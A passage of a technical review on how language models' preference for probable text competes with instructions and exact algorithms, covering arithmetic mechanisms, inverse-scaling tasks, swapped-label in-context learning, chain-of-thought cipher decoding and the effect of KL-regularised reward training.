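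The order here is the reverse of that in modular addition, where memorising came first. In the regression and urn tasks, a memorising network predicts the training tasks better because it uses the fact that only certain tasks occur. In modular addition, the rule gets every training example right, so memorising has no such advantage. The same is true of rot-13, where a table of decoded words can at best match an exact letter rule. This makes ΔL zero or negative, so the formula favours the rule however long training lasts.

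### What extra capacity favours

In both studies, larger networks had a stronger tendency to memorise. In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the threshold for a 4-layer network was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth of the threshold for the 8-layer network, which was twice as wide. Making the smaller network deeper or wider raised its threshold. Widening the larger network made no difference, so the effect may level off. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, but the networks also performed worse.

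Wurgaft and colleagues widened part of each layer and found that memorising became more common. In their formula, β fell exponentially with width, and a smaller β reduces the penalty on complexity. For instance, if memorising had a complexity of 10,000 and the general solution 1,000 (both invented figures), lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would cut the extra penalty on memorising by about two thirds.

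Model size alone gives no general reason to expect rules to replace memorised answers. Scale also includes training data, and more text usually brings more variety, which favours learning rules. Whether this outweighs a larger model's greater capacity to memorise probably depends on the task.

For a cipher, though, a word table may be the wrong thing to compare with the exact rule. A language model already has detailed expectations about text, which it needs for everything else, so a rough decoder that relies on them needs very little extra machinery. Here the exact decoder is the more complex option but has a slightly lower loss, so by the formula, longer training and wider networks should favour it.

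That would be a reason to expect output probability to matter less as models grow, even though the same formula predicts that larger networks memorise more. But the exact decoder's advantage in loss is tiny, because decoded ciphers are rare and likely sentences need little exact decoding. If α were 0.5, an advantage 100 times smaller would take 10,000 times as many training steps to have the same effect. Nobody has fitted the formula to a language model, so this only suggests the direction of each influence.

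### How language models do arithmetic

Researchers looking for algorithms inside ordinary language models have studied arithmetic most closely. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, on short sums such as 226 − 68. To find which parts of a model mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different sum and measured how the answer's probability changed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance. Choosing the answer required only about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5%, in each of the middle and later layers.

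Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern. They call this a "bag of heuristics", in which many weak rules each raise the score of the correct answer slightly.

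Together, a few such rules can identify an answer. A result between 150 and 180 could be any of 31 numbers. If the result is even, 16 are left, and if it ends in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are left. One more rule would pick out 158.

Switching off the neurons for a single pattern lowered accuracy on matching sums by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further because other patterns still supported the answer. Switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular sum brought accuracy close to zero. In copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model saved during training, heuristics accounted for most of the accuracy from the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic to the last. The heuristics accumulated gradually, with no late switch like the one in modular addition.

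This counts against the simplest version of premise 2. Arithmetic is common in training text and has an exact rule, yet the models learned something between a rule and a table, and the researchers report similar results for both sizes of Llama. The heuristics also give some answers more support than others. When the 8-billion-parameter model got a sum wrong, it usually seemed to be because the heuristics supported the correct answer too weakly. In those cases, a preference for common numbers could change the answer more easily than in the modular addition network, where the correct answer has a uniform lead. Nikankin and colleagues didn't test whether the wrong answers were common numbers, so this is only a possibility.

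Later work found more orderly processing. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons that each handle one digit of a three-digit answer. In one example, the model was working on 347 + 231, which is 578. They replaced the activity of the group for the units digit with that group's activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. The answer became 573, with only the last digit changed. The table shows how often such replacements in addition problems changed the model's answer to exactly the expected one.

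| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Even when the answer didn't change completely, the probability moved mainly towards the expected number. These models read a three-digit number as a single token, so the input didn't force them to work digit by digit.

Working digit by digit is a good example of how practice on common cases can help with rare ones. Numbers from 100 to 999 form 810,000 ordered pairs, but only 281 combinations of digits in the same position. A model that learns 7 + 1 in the units place can use it in every sum with those last digits. The main experiments used only sums without carrying, and carrying makes a digit of the answer depend on digits in other positions. However, in a further test on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carrying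 use the same mechanisms. Addition and subtraction used mostly different neurons, so the model doesn't have one procedure for both.

Both Llama models got every test sum right, but the replacements worked less than half as often in the 70-billion-parameter model as in the smaller one. The larger model may handle digits less separately, it may have more backup ways to reach the same answer, or the method may have found less of what matters in it. The figures can't distinguish these explanations.

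Baeumel and colleagues present their result as evidence that models do more than apply heuristics. The two findings could be compatible, because a neuron that responds to 7 + 1 in the units place is both a simple pattern detector and part of a digit-by-digit method. Baeumel and colleagues also describe earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has one pathway that estimates the size of a sum and another that computes its last digit.

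An apparent jumble of heuristics can also turn out to be an algorithm when researchers use the right analysis. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found many frequencies but no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. The equivalent tool for multiplication showed that the small network used discrete logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, since they could only look for patterns that people recognise.

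*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a language model adds several numbers, its internal states cluster around the ten possible digits and separate within each cluster by the amount carried. Errors are concentrated in the zones between clusters, where the model's evidence barely favours one digit over another. A prior could be expected to have the most influence in these zones. If larger models had fewer states there, the accuracy gap would shrink even if the prior stayed as strong.

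### Mechanisms that ignore content

An algorithm that works for any answer has to work the same way on unfamiliar material. The evidence from arithmetic is mixed. The digit groups each produced their own digit largely regardless of the others, which is a limited kind of independence from content. But *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Llama 3 8B, cites earlier findings that models good at ordinary addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols and sometimes gave different answers to A + B and B + A. A model that applied the rules of addition to any input would do neither. However, GPT-4 succeeded on a version of the shift cipher that used numbers instead of letters, which a later section covers.

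Copying is probably the best candidate for a mechanism that ignores content. Language models contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The copied token can be a common word or a meaningless string. Varma and colleagues mention a study in which networks trained with weight decay kept copying in this way, while networks trained without it later replaced copying with memorised associations. They suggest that copying survives, like the rule for modular addition, because it is general and therefore efficient.

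But a model can use a mechanism that ignores content and still produce output that depends on how probable the answer is. Putting a reversed list of words back in order requires only copying, since every word of the answer is in the prompt, yet GPT-4 was much less accurate when the answer was an unlikely sentence. It could presumably copy any of the words, so the difficulty must have been in choosing which one to copy next, where predictions about likely text can interfere with following the instruction. This is a problem for premise 3 in particular, because a larger model would have to learn the right operations and also combine them without being influenced by how likely the resulting text is.

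## Whether larger models also hold stronger expectations about text

The log-odds of a correct answer combine the evidence from the input with the prior. In the arguments so far, the prior mostly stayed fixed while the evidence improved with scale. But the prior that affects a model's answer is its own estimate of which text is usual, which also changes with scale. A small model may only slightly prefer to end *Absence makes the heart grow* with *fonder*, while a large model may be almost certain of it. When someone asks for a different ending, the large model uses the request better but has a stronger expectation to overcome.

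The result depends on which term grows faster in a given case. The table uses made-up numbers for a choice between the requested ending and the familiar one.

| Model | Evidence from the request | Prior | Log-odds | Chance of the requested ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | −1 | 1 | 73% |
| Medium | 4 | −6 | −2 | 12% |
| Large | 10 | −8 | 2 | 88% |

Both terms get larger at every step, yet accuracy falls and then recovers.

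The prior can't grow forever in a model that predicts text accurately. If *fonder* is 100,000 times as common as *heavy* after those words, the prior term should settle near −ln(100,000), or about −11.5. In a deterministic task, only errors in the training text limit the evidence term. That is a reason to expect the evidence to outweigh the prior eventually, but requests for altered proverbs are rare, so training may improve the evidence term very slowly. At the model sizes tested so far, either term could outweigh the other.

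### Tasks that set familiar text against an instruction

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks that show inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as models are trained with more compute. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. They tested model families from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, covering roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²³ training FLOPs (arithmetic operations). They attribute the decline on four tasks to a strong prior, a tendency to repeat memorised text instead of following the prompt. Three of these, Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and Redefine, concern output probability or something close to it. On each, a model is correct if it gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

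In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence that contains an oddity, such as a typo or a changed word in a famous quotation. The prompt includes a partial copy that stops just before the odd word. In one item the sentence contains *prios*, and the options are *prios* and *priors*. Small models usually repeated the error, while larger ones corrected it more often. Accuracy showed signs of recovering at larger sizes in four model families, but the largest model was more accurate than the smallest only in DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

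The decline was stronger in two model families further trained to follow instructions. McKenzie and colleagues found this surprising, since the task is to follow an instruction. Perhaps the people who rated answers for this training preferred clean text, but the experiment didn't test that.

In Memo Trap, models have to finish a familiar phrase with an unfamiliar ending. One item tells the model to write a quote that ends in *heavy*, gives it *Absence makes the heart grow*, and offers *heavy* and *fonder* as the options. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as models got larger. The exceptions were OPT and PaLM, whose accuracy rose slightly at their largest sizes but still fell overall from above chance to below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model.

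In Redefine, the prompt gives a common symbol or word a new meaning. For example, it redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The trends were noisy, but the largest model did worse than the smallest in every family. More than half of the families ended at or below chance.

Crowd workers who answered a sample from each of the three tasks agreed with the official answer every time.

McKenzie and colleagues also followed Anthropic's models through training. At large sizes, accuracy on Memo Trap and Redefine rose and then fell as the models were trained on more text, so the decline came with more training data as well as more parameters. This fits earlier work they cite by Carlini and colleagues, in which models ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of the training data.

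Because the contest rewarded inverse scaling, its results can't show how common the pattern is. The contestants developed their tasks on GPT-3, but the trends also appeared in private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so they aren't specific to one model family. Together the tasks are good evidence that a model's prior expectations about text can gain influence faster than the information in the prompt does, over several orders of magnitude of compute.

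### When performance falls and then recovers

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. Training the largest took about five times as much compute as training any model in the original contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the three tasks described above, with the original prompt and with an added worked example.

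| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Original | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction | With example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | Original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap | With example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | Original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | With example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |

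Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task" that leads to the wrong answer. In Memo Trap, the distractor is to recite the famous quote, and the true task is to change its ending. Small models can do neither and score near chance. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they fall below chance. Large models can ignore the distractor and do what the prompt asks. The researchers call this hypothesis speculative and didn't test it.

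This explanation fits Memo Trap reasonably well, since the 1-billion-parameter model scored close to 50%. It doesn't fit Resisting Correction, where the same model scored 93% and was clearly doing the true task already. Even small networks can learn to copy a word from the prompt. The expectation of correct spelling probably grew between 1 and 8 billion parameters and then competed with the copying. That step also changed the amount of training data as well as model size, because the smallest model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion.

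McKenzie and colleagues are less confident that larger models will override strong priors. They point out that the larger PaLM models scored below the smallest one on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction. In their view, larger models might learn when to rely on the prompt, but further training to match the statistics of text might also make those statistics more prominent in the output. The PaLM results don't settle this, because with only four model sizes, a rise from 31% to 40% on Memo Trap could be the start of a recovery or a small departure from a downward trend.

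The worked examples suggest that ambiguity was part of the problem. In the Resisting Correction item that McKenzie and colleagues print, the sentences copied before the test sentence contain no errors, so they are compatible with an instruction to write each sentence correctly. Wei and colleagues added another complete item from the dataset as an example, in which the copy preserves the test sentence's oddity. With that example, the largest model's error rate fell from 17% to under 2%. A model that simply couldn't override its expectations shouldn't have improved so much.

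On Redefine, the steep decline became nearly flat when the models were given one example. Memo Trap's instruction is harder to misread, and the same help brought the largest model to only 58% on that task.

### Examples with the labels swapped

In other experiments, larger models were better at going against what they learned in training. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested whether models would follow examples that contradict the usual meaning of words. A typical prompt contained 16 film reviews labelled *positive* and 16 labelled *negative*, followed by a new review to label. The researchers swapped a growing share of the example labels but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed fully swapped examples would score far below 50%.

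Averaged across the test datasets, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label swapped. It gave the swapped label more than three quarters of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3, even with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance.

The text-davinci-002 result is hard to attribute to scale, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed that model's size and trained it to follow instructions. PaLM allows a cleaner comparison, since its 8-, 62- and 540-billion-parameter versions share training data and procedure. The larger PaLM models followed swapped labels more than the smaller ones, and the lowest score was 31%.

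Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as *foo* and *bar*, which removes the prior. The larger models lost much less accuracy than the smaller ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored at about chance, while the largest scored well above it. So larger models extract more evidence from examples, whether their priors get stronger or weaker.

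These results may differ from those on Memo Trap partly because the prompts contain more evidence. Memo Trap gives a single instruction, while the swapped-label prompts give 32 examples that all support the swap. If the examples are independent, their contributions to the log-odds add up. Suppose each example adds 0.1 in a small model with prior log-odds of −4, and 0.4 in a large model with prior log-odds of −8.

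| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds in the small model | Log-odds in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.5 | −6.0 |
| 20 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 32 | −0.8 | +4.8 |

With five examples, the large model is further from the requested answer than the smaller one, but with 32, only the large model reaches it. The same two models could therefore show inverse scaling on one test and ordinary improvement on another.

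Experiments with fewer examples are compatible with this. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on prompts with up to eight examples. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified the sentiment of short film reviews correctly 92.5% of the time after eight correctly labeled examples and 47.4% of the time after eight with swapped labels. It thus followed the swapped labels about half the time, too little to count as having learned their new meaning.

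Krishna Kumar concludes that prompting can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size, and reports a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts only predictions that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no prediction can do. The accuracy figures do support the claim that the models failed to adopt the swapped labels, but only with eight examples. Sentiment accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points after one swapped example and by more than 40 after eight, with no sign that the decline had levelled off. More examples might have pushed accuracy well below 50%.

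### Further training and the weight of the prior

In the swapped-label experiments, training PaLM to follow instructions made it worse at following the examples. Even with every label swapped, the instruction-tuned versions' accuracy never fell below chance. But they were better than the original PaLM models at learning meaningless labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens the use of both evidence and the prior, but strengthens the use of the prior more. The steeper decline on Resisting Correction after similar training is consistent with this conclusion.

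A different kind of training had the opposite effect. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, further trained the instruction-tuned PaLM models on 22 datasets in which arbitrary numbers, words or character strings replaced the labels. Without instructions or meaningful labels, a model could work out the task only from the examples.

They then tested the models on swapped labels, scoring a swapped answer as correct. Accuracy rose by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion and 34.0 in the 540-billion, though the training had included no swapped labels. Accuracy had started so low that, on average, the models still did no better than guessing, but they did follow the swap on a few datasets. The smallest model also lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary tasks with meaningful labels, perhaps because it had come to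 ignore useful prior knowledge.

The changes took only one to four thousand training steps. The models appear to have learned a smaller weight for the prior in the log-odds formula without changing size. This makes it less likely that parameter count alone determines how strongly a model's expectations affect its answers.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Some researchers have tried to state a general law for how such errors grow with scale. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases in which one part of a prompt outweighs another. Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), gives the example of a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box. GPT-4o answered 0% when asked briefly how likely the cat was to be alive, but 50% when a longer description of the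 thought experiment surrounded the word *dead*.

To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial pairs of facts that shared most of their words. As an English equivalent, they give *Happy New* followed by *Year* and *Happy Groundhog* followed by *Day*. One fact in each pair appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The relative error rate is

R = P(popular answer | rare prompt) / P(popular answer | popular prompt)

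They report that R rises in proportion to the logarithm of three quantities, namely how much more common the popular fact is, how long the shared wording is relative to the distinctive part, and the number of parameters S:

R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

where γ and S₀ are constants. The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. When the researchers used the fitted laws to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language, the predictions were off by 8% on average. One of those tasks closely resembled Memo Trap, with a request for a proverb that ends in an unusual word.

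If this law held for ordinary training, it would be strong evidence that scale makes the problem worse. But the training set had at most about 20 million tokens, or one token for every 650 parameters in the largest model, compared with about 19 tokens for every parameter in Chinchilla. Developers increase the data along with the model size, which is very different from training a larger model on so little text. The larger models also came from different families, so size wasn't the only thing that varied.

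The formula can't hold indefinitely either, because it has no upper limit, while R can't exceed 1 once a model reliably gives the popular answer to the popular prompt. A perfect predictor of the artificial text would have an R of zero, since each rare prompt always leads to its own answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more and so merge rare facts into common ones. Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they mixed rare tasks into ordinary training text. Their result is probably the better guide, because their set-up is closer to how developers train language models.

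Zhang and colleagues also devised a way to reduce these errors, and it doubles as a test of the Bayesian account. They run the model a second time with the overshadowed words masked, then roughly subtract the second set of log probabilities from the first:

score(y) = log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | masked prompt)

The second term is an estimate of the prior. By Bayes' rule, subtracting the true prior from the log-odds would leave only the evidence. When models wrote their own endings to the proverbs in Memo Trap, subtracting the estimate raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 28.8% to 41.9% and that of Mistral 7B from 31.3% to 42.5%, so the prior caused some of the failures. Both models still got more than half of the proverbs wrong, either because masking gives a poor estimate of the prior or because the evidence was weak.

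### Strong priors in models from 2025

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, ran nine of the prize tasks on three models trained to reason before answering (Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3). They varied the length of the reasoning, not the size of the model.

| Task | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | All three models improved |
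| Memo Trap | o3 and o4-mini improved; Claude Sonnet 4 dropped once it used extended reasoning, then stayed level |
| Redefine | Claude Sonnet 4 improved; o3 and o4-mini were fairly stable |
| Modus Tollens (a rule of logic) | All above 98% at every length |
| Pattern Match Suppression (breaking a repeated pattern) | Claude Sonnet 4 improved |
| Negated questions, and choosing useful new information | All flat |
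| Judging bets, and algebra after misleading examples | Little change, with most models near 100% |

The models did better on strong-prior tasks when they reasoned longer, which implies that they still made errors when they reasoned briefly. The results don't show whether a larger model would have made fewer errors, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Images can create the same kind of conflict. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked models to count features such as the stripes. Leading models averaged 17.05% accuracy across seven kinds of image. Some of these failures may come from misperceiving the images rather than from strong expectations. But removing the background raised accuracy by about 21 points, which suggests that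 familiar surroundings prompted the familiar answer. Accuracy rose to around 40% with more reasoning and then declined. The headline results show that strong priors persisted in capable models, but they don't show that scale strengthened those priors, because they don't include a trend with model size.

### Choosing an ending and writing an answer

Most of the prize results come from comparing two supplied continuations, while McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 write out whole answers. A model can choose the correct continuation of the two and still write a wrong answer. Suppose it gives *heavy* a probability of 10%, *fonder* 5% and *sad* 60%. It passes the two-option test because *heavy* is more probable than *fonder*, but greedy decoding would produce *sad*.

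The reverse can't happen when each option is a single token. If *fonder* is more probable than *heavy*, greedy decoding from the same point can't produce *heavy*. GPT-4's below-chance score on Memo Trap therefore suggests it would also have failed most items if it had written the endings itself. McKenzie and colleagues do show GPT-4 correcting a spelling error in a sentence it was supposed to repeat.

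Chance also affects the two kinds of test differently. A tiny model with no grasp of the task scores about 50% on a two-option test and near 0% on a written one. On Resisting Correction, the 1-billion-parameter PaLM model chose the right word 92.6% of the time, but scored 0.8% when it had to write out reasoning steps and then the answer. Wei, Kim and colleagues attribute such low scores to the small model's inability to reason step by step, so the two conditions differ in more than format. Still, scores that appear to fall with scale on a two-option test could rise from zero on a written one.

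Two-option tests have an advantage for studying scale. They measure the log-odds at a single point in the text, so the length of the answer can't distort the comparison. The prior is also strongest at that point, whereas most words in a decoded cipher message have no single well-known alternative.

Only some of these experiments concern output probability in the strict sense. Memo Trap and Resisting Correction do, because *Absence makes the heart grow heavy* and a sentence containing *prios* are both unlikely text. Redefine does not, because 4 is about as common a digit as 3, and 3 is tempting only because of its association with π. Swapped labels don't either, since *negative* isn't an improbable word, and neither do stripes on a logo. These last three tests involve expectations that arise from part of the prompt. They are relevant because a larger model has to resolve a similar conflict,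 but they can't measure the effect of output probability.

Memo Trap and Resisting Correction are also limited because the correct answer is always the unlikely one. Without matching items where the correct answer is likely, they don't provide an accuracy gap. The evidence is also very easy to obtain in these tasks because the prompt contains the correct word. In a cipher, the model has to compute the answer, which small models can barely do, so the evidence can strengthen much more with scale. A decline on Memo Trap is therefore compatible with a shrinking gap on rot-13.

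Researchers could easily extend Resisting Correction into a fuller test by asking each model in a family to copy both clean and odd sentences, with odd sentences among the examples so that the instruction is unambiguous. Comparing the log-odds of the correct word in clean and odd sentences would show whether the advantage of likely text grows or shrinks with model size, even in models that copy almost everything correctly.

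## Whether step-by-step reasoning and reward training remove the effect

The theories of scale covered so far concern next-token training, and in most of the experiments the models answered immediately. Developers now also let models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. They also use reward training, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful attempts more probable. Either method could weaken the effect of output probability without changing a model's size.

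To stop depending on how probable the correct answer is, a model has to have a correct algorithm and use it to produce the answer. In a test by Musawi and Lu, GPT-4o had the algorithm but didn't follow it. They asked it to write a lookup table pairing each letter with its replacement, and then the encoded or decoded text. The tables were correct for both English and nonsense. But at a shift of 3, the text after the table was right for 80% of the English items and only 6% of the nonsense ones. At a shift of 6, it was right for 10% of the English items and none of the nonsense ones.

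### Decoding words letter by letter

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) is the most detailed study of written steps and output probability. The researchers built seven-letter words by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter one, so every word had the same length and number of tokens. They used GPT-2 to measure how probable each word was after *The word is*, then sorted the words into five bins evenly spaced in log probability. The most probable bin contains words like *mariner* and *shrines*, and the least probable contains strings like *xcbrouw*. Each bin had 100 words for testing and 50 more for checking a statistical model of the results.

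They encoded the words at all 25 shifts and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B at a temperature of 0. The prompts differed in what the model had to write before its answer.

| Prompt | What the model writes first | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 0% at most shifts |
| Letter steps | The decoded form of each letter | 32% on average |
| Arithmetic steps | Each letter's position in the alphabet, a subtraction, and the resulting letter | Higher than with letter steps |
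| Number sequence | The same subtraction, on numbers that never stand for letters | Nearly perfect |

Prabhakar and colleagues conclude from the number task that GPT-4 had the reasoning abilities it needed to decode the ciphers. If a chain of thought made it reason purely by rule, it should have decoded the letters nearly perfectly too. The result rules out subtraction as the main difficulty, but it doesn't show that the prior caused the errors, because the number task also leaves out converting between letters and positions and joining letters into a word. A sequence of numbers such as 18, 19, 0, 24 also has no obvious familiar alternative that the model might write instead.

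To separate the influences on GPT-4's accuracy with letter steps, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which treats the log-odds of a correct answer as a weighted sum:

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × (output log probability) + β₂ × (input log probability) + β₃ × (frequency of the shift in web text) + β₄ × (shift) + β₅ × min(shift, 26 − shift)

The weight β₁ is a probability slope. The last term is included because a model can undo a shift of 25 by moving each letter either back 25 places or forward one. Every predictor except the input's probability had a significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵), so the slope was still not zero when the model wrote out its steps. McCoy and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-4. Step-by-step prompts raised its overall accuracy, but accuracy still depended on output probability and task frequency.

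The other predictors show that the steps involved real computation. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25, as expected if each place moved along the alphabet carries some risk of error. At shifts of 20 to 23, many of GPT-4's wrong letters were those it would have reached by moving the right distance in the wrong direction. Accuracy also jumped at 13, which should be the hardest shift by this reasoning but is the most common in training text. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

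GPT-4 also depended on the letters it had written. When the prompt told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt. Many of its answers were then high-probability words related to the instructions, such as *encryption* and *Javascript*. Errors in the worked example hardly mattered, as GPT-4 did about as well when the example's decoded letters were random.

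### Where the prior enters a chain of thought

Output probability could affect each step, since *r* is a likely next letter once a model has written *m*, *a*, *r*, *i*, *n* and *e*. It could also affect the final answer, when the model joins the letters. If the steps give *s*, *t*, *a* and *z*, a model might still answer *stay*.

Prabhakar and colleagues compared GPT-4's steps with its final answers for 100 words from the most probable bin and 100 from the least probable, at shifts of 4 and 13. The table rearranges their counts.

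| Cipher and words | Steps all correct | Final answer correct | Correct steps, wrong answer | Wrong steps, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, probable | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| Rot-4, improbable | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Rot-13, probable | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
| Rot-13, improbable | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |

On rot-13, output probability moved GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 70%. Yet the steps were entirely correct for 16 words in both bins. On rot-4 the steps were right for 26 and 21 words, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the effect therefore seems to have arisen when GPT-4 turned its steps into an answer. (The steps for probable words could still have contained fewer errors each, which a count of perfect sets would miss.)

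When its rot-13 steps were right, GPT-4 gave a final answer that didn't match them for 1 of the 16 probable words and 9 of the 16 improbable ones. This is the clearest case of a model working out the correct answer and then not giving it.

The last column shows how the same tendency can help. On rot-4, GPT-4 recovered from wrong steps for 34 probable words but only 1 improbable one, presumably because knowing English helps it repair a misspelled *mariner* but not a misspelled *xcbrouw*. On rot-13 it also recovered 19 of the improbable words. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also decode rot-13 directly, from memory of this common cipher.

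If GPT-4 had copied its rot-13 steps into the answer, the accuracy gap would have vanished, but only because accuracy would have been 16% for both kinds of word. Relying on the prior is sensible when the steps are this unreliable. If letter errors are independent, getting 16% of seven-letter words right means getting about 77% of letters right, an error rate e of 23%. By the formula 25(1 − e)/e from the one-letter example, the steps then favour the word they spell over a neighbour differing in one letter by only about 84 to 1. *Stay* is surely more than 84 times as common as *staz*, so it is the better answer even when the steps spell *staz*. With an error rate of 0.1%, the steps would favour the spelled word by about 25,000 to 1, and a model that weighed them properly would seldom give a different answer.

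These two shifts may not be typical. Prabhakar and colleagues report that GPT-4's final answers were generally less accurate than its steps would have been, but in three of the four rows above the final answers were more accurate. The pattern also appears in a later model, GPT-4o, which wrote out letter mappings when Musawi and Lu asked it in an open-ended way to decode a message. It decoded 80% of English texts and 40% of nonsense ones at a shift of 6, and 68% and 32% at a shift of 9. Some of its wrong answers followed correct steps.

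### What reward training does to a preference for likely answers

Reward training changes the model itself. In the usual set-up, an automatic checker gives an output a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Many recipes also apply a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the original model's probability for output y, p(y) the new model's probability, r(y) the reward and b the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

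J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − b × Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and it is zero only when they are identical. Collecting the terms gives

J(p) = b ln Z − b × Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p\*(y)], where p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b)/Z

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities p\*(y) add up to 1. Nothing in the first term depends on p. The remaining sum is again a divergence, so J is highest when p equals p\*. The best possible model therefore gives each output a probability proportional to p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b).

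For a correct answer c and a wrong answer w, this means

ln[p\*(c)/p\*(w)] = ln[p₀(c)/p₀(w)] + [r(c) − r(w)]/b

The formula also holds for final answers that follow a chain of thought. The reward depends only on the answer, so training multiplies the probability of every chain leading to the same answer by the same factor.

This has the same form as the log-odds version of Bayes' rule. Reward adds a constant in favour of the correct answer, while the original model's preference keeps a coefficient of 1. If the original preference rises with output probability, the new one rises by just as much, although the accuracy gap can shrink a great deal.

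Suppose the wrong answer starts out 1,000 times as likely as the correct one, and the correct one earns 1 more unit of reward.

| Penalty strength (b) | Factor gained by the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 7 | Wrong answer ahead by about 135 to 1 |
| 0.2 | about 148 | Wrong answer ahead by about 7 to 1 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | Correct answer ahead by about 22 to 1 |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | Correct answer ahead by about 485,000 to 1 |

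The two answers tie when b is about 0.145. For any fixed b, a correct answer that starts far enough behind still loses.

Some recipes leave out the penalty, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe as optional in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Without it, the best possible model puts all its probability on correct answers for every training question, and the original preference has no influence.

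Real training can fall well short of that optimum because it learns only from outputs the model produces. If the correct answer comes up once in 1,000 attempts and the procedure makes 16 attempts at the question, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1.6%. If it comes up once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.0016%. Answers the model never samples never earn a reward, so the prior still affects what the model can learn, even with no penalty.

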